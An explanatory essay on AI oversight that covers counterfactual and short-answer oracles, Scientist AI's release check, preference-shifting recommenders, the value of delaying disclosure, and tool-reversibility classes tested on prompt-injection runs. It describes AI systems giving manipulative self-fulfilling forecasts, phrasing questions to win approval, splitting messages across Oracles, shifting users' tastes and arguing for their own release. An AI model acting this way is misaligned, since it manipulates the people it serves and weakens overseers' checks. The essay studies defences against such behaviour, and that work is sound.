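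*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a more modest aim, that people can stop the AI's work halfway and leave little trace of it. In its example, an AI told to paint a car pink builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. To make the plan abortable, the AI designs the machines so that a single instruction makes them all destroy themselves. An AI's private research can meet this standard, because the laboratory can stop the program and erase the drafts. But if the scientist has already read half of the report, stopping the AI only keeps the second half from her, and she still knows the first.

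### Asking a mentor first

Another approach is for the AI to ask a person before doing anything it may be unable to undo. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that this can work in a mathematical model. They illustrate the difficulty with an AI that faces two untried actions, one leading permanently to high rewards and the other to low rewards. It has no information about which is which, and it can't safely find out by trying one.

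The paper's AI can ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do in its situation. It compares each new situation with those in which she has already given guidance. If none is similar enough to support what it is about to do, it asks again. Under the paper's assumptions, the average amount by which it does worse than the mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

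That share can shrink very slowly. Leaving out the other factors in the formula, the limit on the number of questions in *T* steps grows like

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1, but about 530,000 when *n* is 10, or more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that giving the AI data to learn from beforehand could reduce the number considerably.

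Each of those questions is an output that the mentor reads, but the model leaves out any effect that reading it has on her. In the model, what happens next depends on the current situation and the AI's action, not on whether the AI asked first. The mentor's choice is also a fixed function of the situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) likewise treats the mentor's policy as fixed. An earlier paper on learning from a mentor, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), suggests that the mentor could be a human and does not require her to be close to optimal.

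Answering an AI's questions would change a human mentor. If the AI asks a chemist whether it should heat two substances together, she learns that it considers the combination worth trying. After hundreds of questions, she may know most of its research plan, or she may get tired and approve whatever it proposes. An AI that benefits from her approval also has a reason to phrase its questions so that she says yes.

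Asking a human is still often sensible. A surgeon standing by to take over from a surgical robot can prevent a permanent injury, and the robot does little harm by telling her about the patient. The disclosure is irreversible, but it is worth making to avoid an irreversible mistake. Someone has to make that judgement, however, and might decide differently about a research AI asking about a dangerous virus.

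### One research AI and four outputs

Suppose the laboratory's research AI spends a month looking for a flaw in a widely used encryption program. The laboratory could handle the result in four ways.

| Output | Who learns something | What the laboratory can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A log that nobody reads | Nobody | Erase it and restore the machine |
| A proof-checker's verdict | Whoever sees the verdict | Keep the details secret |
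| A report to one scientist | One known person | Ask her for secrecy while somebody repairs the program |
| A published paper | Anyone | Help to provide a patch |

**The unread log** meets all three conditions for exact restoration if the machine is sealed and the laboratory erases the log and every copy. These assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. If the log ends up in another model's training data, that model becomes a recipient. Staff who see the AI stop after three days instead of thirty may guess that it found something. Leaving the log unread also prevents anyone from benefiting from it.

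The verdict comes from a proof-checker, software that tests every step of a formal proof. The laboratory writes down a precise claim beforehand, for example that an attacker can recover the key within a certain number of steps. The scientist sees only whether the checker has accepted a proof. If the checker works properly and the claim describes the program correctly, she doesn't have to trust the AI.

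The verdict still changes what she believes. Suppose she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the claim was true. An accepted proof makes her nearly certain. If the AI would prove a true claim of this kind half the time, a month without a proof lowers her estimate to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 per cent. If an accepted proof becomes public, attackers will learn that the flaw is worth looking for, even though nobody has told them where it is.

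The report explains how the flaw works, which the scientist needs to know to help repair it. It also gives the AI's opinion of how serious the flaw is and what she should study next, neither of which the checker has tested. Waghmare and Sufi's rules put intended delivery to outsiders in their most restrictive class, so the report's class under those rules depends on whether she counts as an outsider. Under the definition used here, she is a recipient either way.

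The published paper clearly falls in that class. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator move many actions to a less restrictive class by recording a reason, but they never allow this for disclosures. Even if somebody writes a patch, not every owner will install it.

A strict reversibility rule allows the log and forbids the other three equally, although showing one word to one scientist is usually much less dangerous than publishing a paper anyone can read. The laboratory can start with the log and move down the table later if it decides the benefits are worth the risk, but it can't undo that move, because the scientist will remember the verdict and the paper's readers will have copies.

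## Can an AI's answers be designed so that their influence is limited?

A laboratory can't undo an answer its AI has given, but it can influence which answers the AI gives and why. Some designs remove the AI's *incentive* to influence people, so that it gains nothing by changing what they do. Others narrow its *choice* of answers, so that it has less room to pick one for its consequences. A few try to reduce the *effect* of an answer on the people who read it. These aims are separate, and a design can achieve the first two without the third. For example, a clinical thermometer has no incentives and no choice about what it shows, but a family may still go to hospital because of a reading of 40 degrees.

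### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast can change the event it is about. It is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people read it and act on it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a respected AI that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence because of the prediction, and the company fails.

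Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a small model of the problem. They use the word Oracle for an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. Theirs was a simple neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies made 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read a forecast, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit became

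0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (forecast).

Take the company that would make 6 if nobody read anything. Its profit depends on the forecast like this:

| Forecast that people read | Profit that follows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

A forecast of 6 is too low once people have read it. Raising it to 7.8 doesn't help, because the profit then rises again. To find the forecast *p* that comes true, write *u* for the unread profit and solve

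*p* = 0.7*u* + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 1.75*u*.

If the Oracle's reward depends on whether its published forecasts turn out right, it will learn to answer 10.5. That answer is accurate, but it also raises the company's profit by 75%, which nobody asked the Oracle to do.

In this model, each company has only one forecast that would come true if announced. When there are several, an AI that preferred one outcome could announce the forecast that leads to it and still be right every time.

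### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to ask a counterfactual question, which is a question about what would happen if nobody read the answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as next year's profit.
2. The Oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read what it writes.
3. In most cases, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
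4. In a few cases, chosen at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the true figure, compares the two automatically and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

Let *o* be the answer and *F* the true value, and let *I* be 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. One suitable reward is

−*I* × (*F* − *o*)².

The Oracle's answer can affect its reward only when nobody reads it, because *I* is 0 when people do. Its best answer is therefore the average value it expects *F* to have if the answer stays hidden, and a hidden answer can't influence *F*. For the company in the table, that value is 6.

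Everitt and colleagues analyse the same design with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows run from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward, so the system can increase its reward by changing the world. Hiding the answer removes the first arrow, and fixing the reward at zero removes the second. The Oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it.

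In the experiment, the Oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on answers that people read. For those, it forecast *u*, but the profit was 1.3*u*. Their squared error, averaged over the 26 companies, should settle at about 19, or a typical error of 4.4.

So the design removes the Oracle's incentive to give manipulative answers, but its answers can still influence what happens. Publishing the honest forecast of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8, and a truthful answer can still start a panic. The design also doesn't limit the Oracle's choice of answers, since they can be any length.

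The design also needs some care in use:

- **The machine must be able to score hidden answers.** If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the system hides the reply, somebody has to test the treatment anyway. Otherwise the Oracle has no reason to be right about such questions.
- **People mustn't ask again.** Suppose investors respond to every hidden answer by putting the same question to another Oracle until they get a reply they can read. Each Oracle is then forecasting a world in which people read a forecast like its own, and the best answer goes back up to 10.5.
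- **Learning is slow.** The Oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one in a hundred, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored examples.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also make a more basic assumption, that the AI tries to get as much reward as possible. They are deliberately pessimistic about how clever it is, assuming that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. But their argument doesn't cover an AI that has picked up some other aim in training and pursues it even when its reward is fixed at zero.

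### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has proposed a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent such aims from forming. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk to two common training methods. A system trained to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. A system rewarded for answers people approve of has an incentive to influence what they approve of.

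The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. This estimate is meant to match the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from broad starting assumptions and all the training data. Before training, the developers mark each item in the data as either an established fact or something that somebody said. For example, a web page arguing that the Earth is flat is recorded as a claim that a certain society made in 2025. The Predictor is therefore trained to explain why people make such claims rather than to repeat them.

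During training, the effects of publishing an answer must never count for or against the Predictor. This rule applies to choosing between versions of the Predictor as well as to rewarding it. Suppose a developer publishes company forecasts from two versions, and one proves more accurate because investors tend to follow its forecasts. If she keeps that version because of its accuracy, she is selecting for influence, which the rule forbids. She may still add what happened to the data for a later training run, as an ordinary record of events.

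Rewarding accuracy would not be enough, as a toy example from the paper shows. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right is whatever the system last forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system that favoured one spot could forecast a 75 per cent chance of moving right when the counter was to the left of it, and 25 per cent when it was to the right. The counter would drift towards the spot and stay near it, even though every forecast was correct.

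Bengio and colleagues therefore ask that training treat futures alike if the prior assumptions and past evidence give no way to distinguish them. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a Predictor that fully met this standard could not steer the counter to ten steps right of the centre, because it would have to push equally towards ten steps left. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the counter to the centre.

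### Treating release as an action

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides whether to release the Predictor's answers. The designers name a harmful event *H*, and the Predictor estimates the probability of *H* twice, once assuming the Scaffold releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by some threshold *α* or more.

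The table shows how this would work with *α* set at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.18 | Release |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

The last row adds ten percentage points of risk and still passes, while the middle row adds one and fails. A designer who worries about harms that are already likely would need a lower threshold.

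The check assumes that withholding is the cautious option. That is usually right when someone asks about viruses, but not when someone asks how to stop a wound bleeding. The check also uses refusal as its only baseline, so it doesn't count any harm from information that a refusal reveals.

Answers that are each acceptable can also be harmful together. Suppose twenty answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, and the effects add. Each answer passes easily, but together they raise the risk from 1 per cent to about 6.9 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing a fixed total among a limited number of releases, much as a clinic does with a privacy budget.

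### How strong is the safety argument?

The check is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm, so the paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that gets them wrong in a dangerous, coordinated way. Its main theorem says that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The random networks from which training might start can be sorted into groups whose members fit the training target about equally well. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply a group's dangerous share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most *R* × *C*, or one in a million.

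Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

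The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a lot here, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might lead a Predictor to approve all 10,000 replies. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happened to coincide with changes that barely affect the training score.

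The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards the harmful outcome, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate steering than in a system trained for approval, but it isn't a measurement. The paper describes requirements for a system without reporting one that meets them, and it gives no working method for, say, sorting facts from claims.

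The safety argument is also deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or prompts written to trick the system. It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor and interactions between several Predictors. The designers must also choose the right harmful event.

The training is meant to remove the AI's incentive to influence people. The release check limits only the effects that the designers have named and the Predictor predicts. An answer that passes the check affects its reader as much as the same answer would from any other source.

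### When several answers would all come true

The Predictor can forecast what will happen after people read its answer, so Scientist AI does not need to ask about a world in which nobody reads the answer. But the Scaffold may find several answers, each of which would come true if people read it. Bengio and colleagues let it choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

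Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, agrees that the system should forecast the world in which people have read the answer. He objects to counterfactual questions because they describe a world where nobody reads the answer, although the person asking does read it. An investor who reads the forecast of 6 wants to know what the company will make, which is 7.8.

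That objection is fair when the reader wants to know what will actually happen, but sometimes she needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose a forecast predicts that a flood will kill 300 people in a valley, and everyone reads it and leaves. The forecast was useful because it described what would have happened without it. A forecast that accounted for its own effect might predict no deaths, and people might then stay.

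Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the answer is 10 per cent, people put in little money or effort, and the chance is 10 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, people work hard, investors fund the company, and the chance is 90 per cent. An answer of 80 per cent also comes true, but it is unstable, because a forecast that starts slightly lower will fall to 10 per cent if the system keeps revising it to match people's reactions. Whichever number the system picks, it makes a decision about her company, and nothing in her question gives it a basis for that decision.

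Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of values, which a fixed rule determines. Let *f*(*S*) be the chance of success if the system announces the set *S*. An acceptable answer *C* satisfies

*C* = { *f*(*S*) : *S* is any part of *C* }.

If the founder takes any part of the answer seriously and acts on it, the resulting chance of success is still in the answer. The answer also contains no value that couldn't come about in this way. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest such set, and his rule is to report that one. The system starts with the chance of success when it gives no answer, adds the chances that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and repeats this until no new values appear. If it rounds the values, the process ends after a finite number of steps.

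In Heitzig's worked version, the start-up has a 40 per cent chance if the system says nothing. The smallest set runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with a few scattered values up to 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 because the process starts below the tipping point at 80 and slides down. A founder might well find this discouraging. Heitzig also offers a wider rule that includes every individual percentage that would come true if announced, which gives a range from 10 to 90 per cent. Announcing that range gives the founder a chance of about 41 per cent, almost the same as silence, though this is partly because the example assumes that vague answers pull the result back towards 40.

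The company forecasts give a simpler case. Suppose that the answer must be one unbroken range, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the reactions to the single figures in it. Heitzig shows that the answer then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts lead to. For the company in the table, the answer is 6 to 10.5, and its profit will end up between 7.8 and 10.5.

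This design limits choice. Heitzig says he isn't trying to limit influence, because people consult an Oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. Some choice remains, since a designer must decide between the smaller set and the wider one, and the founder may react differently to each. But the designer decides once, in advance, without knowing whose company the decision will affect.

One weakness of the rule is that it depends on the system's estimates of how people would react to answers it never gives. Only the answer it announces is tested against events. If the other estimates are wrong or slanted, the set will be too, even if the system followed the rule exactly. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

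### Very short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the Oracle's choice more bluntly, to a short list of permitted answers. In the strictest version, it can say only yes or no. The idea is that manipulating somebody takes a message of some minimum length, so designers should keep answers well below that length. The persuasion experiments offer some indirect support, since an AI lost its lead over human debaters once researchers held it to the humans' length and speed.

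However, a series of short answers can carry a longer message. Twenty yes-or-no replies allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences, enough to spell out any four-letter word or give away any six-digit passcode. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the Oracle's reward to depend on one reply at a time, so that it can't gain by spreading a message over several.

Splitting an answer among several Oracles can still produce a dangerous message. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying the right one takes ten yes-or-no replies, but the designers trust no message longer than five replies. They could ask one Oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each Oracle could supply part of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it worked. The designers therefore need to check and reward the first half before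 they ask for the second.

Even a one-word answer can disclose something dangerous if the question contains the rest of the information. If a scientist describes a change to a virus and asks whether the altered virus would spread between people, a yes or no may be all she was missing. Restricting an AI to short answers limits how much it can choose, but not how much its answers matter.

Short answers can also be self-fulfilling, because in this design people always read them. Suppose the Oracle is asked whether a bank will fail. If it says no or stays silent, the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it says yes, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95 per cent. "No" would be right 90 per cent of the time and "yes" 95 per cent of the time, so an Oracle rewarded for being right says yes and probably causes a fairly healthy bank to fail.

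Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions where giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The bank question fails that test because the best answer is no if the Oracle gives no answer and yes if it gives one. Developers could also combine the two designs by hiding some of the short answers and scoring only those. The Oracle would then have few answers to choose from and no incentive to pick one for its effects.

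When people can read every answer, the Oracle can help with questions nobody could score otherwise. Suppose a funder wants to know which of fifty research projects is the most promising. She can fund the Oracle's suggestion along with another project picked at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its suggestion turns out. She doesn't have to define success in advance, because she can judge the results herself. However, the Oracle may learn to suggest projects that impress her, even if other projects are better.

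### Incentives to change what people want

An AI that learns from people's reactions can also gain by changing their preferences. Suppose a video service trains a system to keep a user watching. The system could recommend what she already enjoys, which gets 6 hours of viewing this month and 6 next month. Or it could push her towards angry political videos, which get 5 hours this month and, once her tastes have changed, 9 next month. The second plan gets 14 hours in total and the first gets 12, so the system has an incentive to change her tastes.

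Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The designer marks some part of the world as delicate, here the user's preferences. The system then gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part. In the example, the system would score next month's videos as if her tastes had developed without its influence. If the angry videos would then get only 3 hours, that plan scores 8, and the system prefers the plan that scores 12.

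*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea more widely. Its agents work out which action would be best in an imagined world that deliberately differs from the real world, then take that action in the real one. One agent has a terminal through which people can keep correcting its goals, and the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those corrections.

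Like counterfactual questions, these methods limit a system's incentive to influence the user but don't prevent the influence itself. A system that gains nothing by changing the user's tastes may still change them by accident, since a year of cooking videos can make someone fonder of cooking. Its recommendations may also suit her less well over time, because it plans for the tastes she would have developed without it.

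Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to limit a recommender's effect on users' preferences directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They use records of how people behaved with earlier recommenders to predict, before deployment, how a new one would change their preferences. They then penalise the system when those changes depart from ones the designer considers safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender's interference. In tests with simulated users, this avoided manipulative recommendations while still keeping users engaged, but the results don't show how well the method would predict changes in real people.

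As with an impact penalty that counts changes to the reader, someone has to specify which changes are acceptable. If a user asks an AI to help her learn to enjoy opera, a method that protects her existing tastes would treat the change she asked for as an error.

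## What should be decided before information is released?

Even if an AI has no incentive to influence anyone, someone must decide whether to release its outputs and to whom. This decision, made before disclosure, is called a release check. The decision can also be to wait, since an output withheld today can still be released later.

### What waiting is worth

The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains the value of waiting using land development, which it treats as irreversible. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year. If she expects to know more by then about what the forest is worth, she has a reason to wait, even if clearing it looks slightly better today.

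The same reasoning applies to a research finding. Suppose a finding is harmless with probability 0.8, in which case publishing it is worth 10. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and publishing it is worth −20. Publishing now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

That is better than nothing, so a laboratory that could only choose between now and never would publish. But suppose a review can establish for certain which kind of finding it is, and the delay costs 1 if the finding is harmless. The laboratory then publishes only harmless findings, which is worth

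0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.

The review is therefore worth an extra 3.2. It avoids an expected harm of 4 and costs an expected 0.8 in delay.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let θ stand for whatever the decision-maker doesn't yet know. Let *B*(1, θ) be the later benefit of going ahead and *B*(0, θ) the later benefit of holding back. If she waits, the value of learning θ before she chooses is

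E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over everything θ might be. The result is never negative, because somebody who has learned more can still make the choice she would have made anyway. In the example, it is 7.2 − 3.2 = 4, since publishing after the delay without learning anything would be worth 3.2. The formula doesn't assume any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the averages and ignored what they might learn by waiting.

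Delaying a release is useful only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still withhold the information afterward. A laboratory that holds back a paper for a month without asking anyone about it accepts the drawbacks of delay for no benefit.

The review also has to be fairly accurate. If it catches 90 per cent of harmful findings and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of harmless ones, following its advice is worth about 6.1. If it catches half of the harmful findings and wrongly blocks 30 per cent of the harmless ones, following its advice is worth about 3.0, which is less than publishing immediately.

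In practice, the estimate of harm may matter more than the value of waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In the example above, if the harm were 60 instead of 20, publishing at once would be worth −4, and the laboratory would hold back even without considering the value of waiting.

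Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". But people sometimes learn how dangerous a research finding is only by sharing it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about a botulinum toxin whose discoverers withheld its sequence. Withholding it severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and other laboratories corrected the first findings only after they received strains of the bacterium.

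### When silence can't be undone

In a 1980 trial, doctors gave lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, to about half of 95 patients with suspected heart attacks and gave the others a placebo. Within six weeks, nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on the placebo. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators attributed the difference to chance, the drug's development ended for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

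During the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs in the same class as lorcainide. Later trials found that these drugs increased deaths. The lorcainide investigators published their results only after patients had died, and wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

It is hard to say how many lives an earlier paper would have saved. The trial was small, although *Outcome based subgroup analysis* calculates that chance alone would produce such a difference only about 1 per cent of the time. Doctors also kept prescribing these drugs after other researchers published doubts in 1983.

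If people are dying during the review, the delay reduces the value of publishing a harmless finding by much more than 1. Suppose it reduces the value by 6. Reviewing first is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2, so publishing at once, which is worth 4, is better. The two options are equal when the reduction is 5.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. A government can't recover what it spends on cutting emissions, which favours waiting, but it also can't remove the pollution that builds up while it waits, which favours acting now. In the paper's example, a policy costs $2 billion, and the government can adopt it now or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollutant is. Waiting is better by $87 million if 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, but acting now is better by $162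 million if only 1 per cent does.

Publishing a finding and withholding it can both cause irreversible loss, so a general preference for caution doesn't settle whether to publish. Lewis and colleagues write that publishing the bird flu papers might help somebody who wanted to start an epidemic, while withholding them might hinder scientists watching for a natural one. A release check therefore needs a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it.

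### Sorting actions in advance

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, too many for anyone to study each one at length. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting actions beforehand into five classes, each with a suggested rule. They applied the scheme to 536 tools, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, from 20 servers that connect language models to other software.

| Class | What happens if the call succeeds | Suggested rule | Tools |
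|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside changes | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act without approval | 115 |

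Intended disclosure to outsiders always belongs in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything (115 of 203) are in that class. The study counted tools rather than calls, so this doesn't mean that agents use them often.

The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from an AI system, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, again with AI help. For most, he approved ratings that the AI had proposed in batches. He left two tools unrated. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi stress that this review was not an independent check and doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

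Sufi reviewed 34 tools labeled R4 (irreversible) and kept the label for 30, but he also moved 35 tools from lower classes into R4. Of the 31 tools he reviewed in R1 (fully reversible), he kept only one there. If his ratings are right, many irreversible actions were originally put in lower classes, and agents can fully undo far fewer actions than the original labels suggest. That would be a problem for a rule that lets agents use any R1 tool first and notify people afterwards.

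Waghmare and Sufi also tested how well the scheme would catch attacks, using 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Of these runs, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

They compared two rules for when an agent must ask a person. Under the simpler rule, the agent must ask before any action that writes or changes something. The other, called a session guard, also depends on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, it must ask before any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

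The session guard would have stopped the agent to ask for approval in all 29 cases, and the simpler rule would have done so in 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the session guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run under either rule.

All 11 extra cases depend on how Waghmare and Sufi classified visits to web pages, which can carry private data to someone else's server. When they counted these visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18 attacks.

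The researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out the 18 successful attacks they couldn't trace to an action, and that it covers only one model. Nobody was asked for approval, so the test can't show whether people would have refused the right requests or whether the agents would still have finished their work. It also doesn't measure how much harm the guard would prevent in real use.

Asking for approval more often is not always safer. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who face constant requests get tired and approve them without much thought. They also point out that asking for approval after a message has gone out "records consent too late". Of the 63 papers and other public documents about AI agents they examined, 40 made clear how agents get access to tools, but only six made clear where the system stops for approval, and only two how it recovers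 from mistakes. Some systems may have controls that nobody has described in public.

### Content, recipient and purpose

R4 applies to sending out a shop's opening hours as well as a patient's diagnosis, so a release check also has to cover what a message contains, who will receive it and why. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy built on this idea, holds that information should flow in ways that suit the situation in which people share it.

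Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a program that applies the theory to AI agents. For each piece of information in a draft message, the program identifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which people share it. It then decides whether to allow or withhold that piece.

Suppose the firm's agent drafts an email to one customer that mentions a discount another customer agreed in confidence. The check should remove the mention of the discount. If the email were going to the firm's accountant, who needs the figure for the books, the check should leave it in.

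Microsoft's PrivacyChecker cut the share of test cases in which an agent leaked something it shouldn't have from 33.06 to 8.32 per cent with GPT-4o, and from 36.08 to 7.30 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. In a harder test, where agents based on OpenAI's o3 had three working tools, the share fell only from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent. Microsoft was testing its own program. The models are also no longer new, so current systems may do better. But even at 7.30 per cent, an agent would leak something in about seven of every hundred similar cases, and nobody could recall the leaked information.

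Stricter checking can also withhold information people need. In a related project, Microsoft told models to reason about what was appropriate to share before they replied. The small model Mistral-7B went from leaking in 47.9 per cent of cases to 28.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Llama-3.1-8B leaked slightly more than before. Further training that rewarded both discretion and finishing the task raised Mistral's helpfulness to 1.84, with leaks in 31.1 per cent of cases.

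Contextual integrity works best where people broadly agree on what is appropriate, as they do about medical records. People agree less about dangerous research, but the content and the recipient still matter. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a finding adds to what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to release. They also advise looking ahead, because a method that is too expensive to misuse today may soon be cheap.

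The decision also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. If they are a few highly skilled groups, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps everyone else. But if they are many people with little skill, publishing even such a fact may help those who couldn't have found it themselves.

### Widening the audience in stages

A laboratory can show a finding to a few people first and widen the audience as it learns more. Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between secrecy and full publication, including checks on who gets access. The aim is to help people who can build defences more than people who want to do harm.

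For example, if a research AI finds a flaw in an encryption program, the laboratory might first ask one specialist whether the flaw is real. It could then tell the people who maintain the program, so they can write a patch. After that, it could warn large users that they will need to install an update, without explaining why, and publish the details once most of them have installed it. Each step is irreversible, but the laboratory can still choose not to take the later ones, and what it learns from each step helps it decide whether to continue.

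The risk of a leak grows with the audience. Return to the finding that is worth 7.2 after a perfect review, and suppose that each person involved in the review has an independent 1 per cent chance of making it public. If *n* people see it, and a leak does the full harm whenever the finding is harmful, the review is worth roughly

7.2 − 4 × (1 − 0.99^*n*).

| People who see the finding | Value of the review |
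|---|---|
| 1 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 6.82 |
| 100 | 4.66 |
| 200 | 3.74 |

A review with about 160 readers is worth no more than publishing immediately. As with the unilateralist's curse, whether the information gets out depends on the least careful reader.

A single reader looks best in the table only because the table assumes the review is always right. One specialist may miss a danger that ten would have spotted, so the laboratory has to weigh a larger group's better judgement against the greater chance of a leak. It should also decide beforehand what answer at each stage would make it stop. Otherwise it may keep showing the information to more people just because nobody has objected.

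### The reviewer has already read it

A person who reviews an output before its release has already received the information in it. If she decides that it is too dangerous to release, she can keep it from others, but she will still know it.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes the same difficulty for buyers of information: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has no need to pay for it.

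Reading an AI's output may also change the reviewer's judgement of whether it is safe to release. A report, unlike a leaked key, may contain a convincing argument for its own release. If the argument is wrong and she accepts it, the check has failed at its first step.

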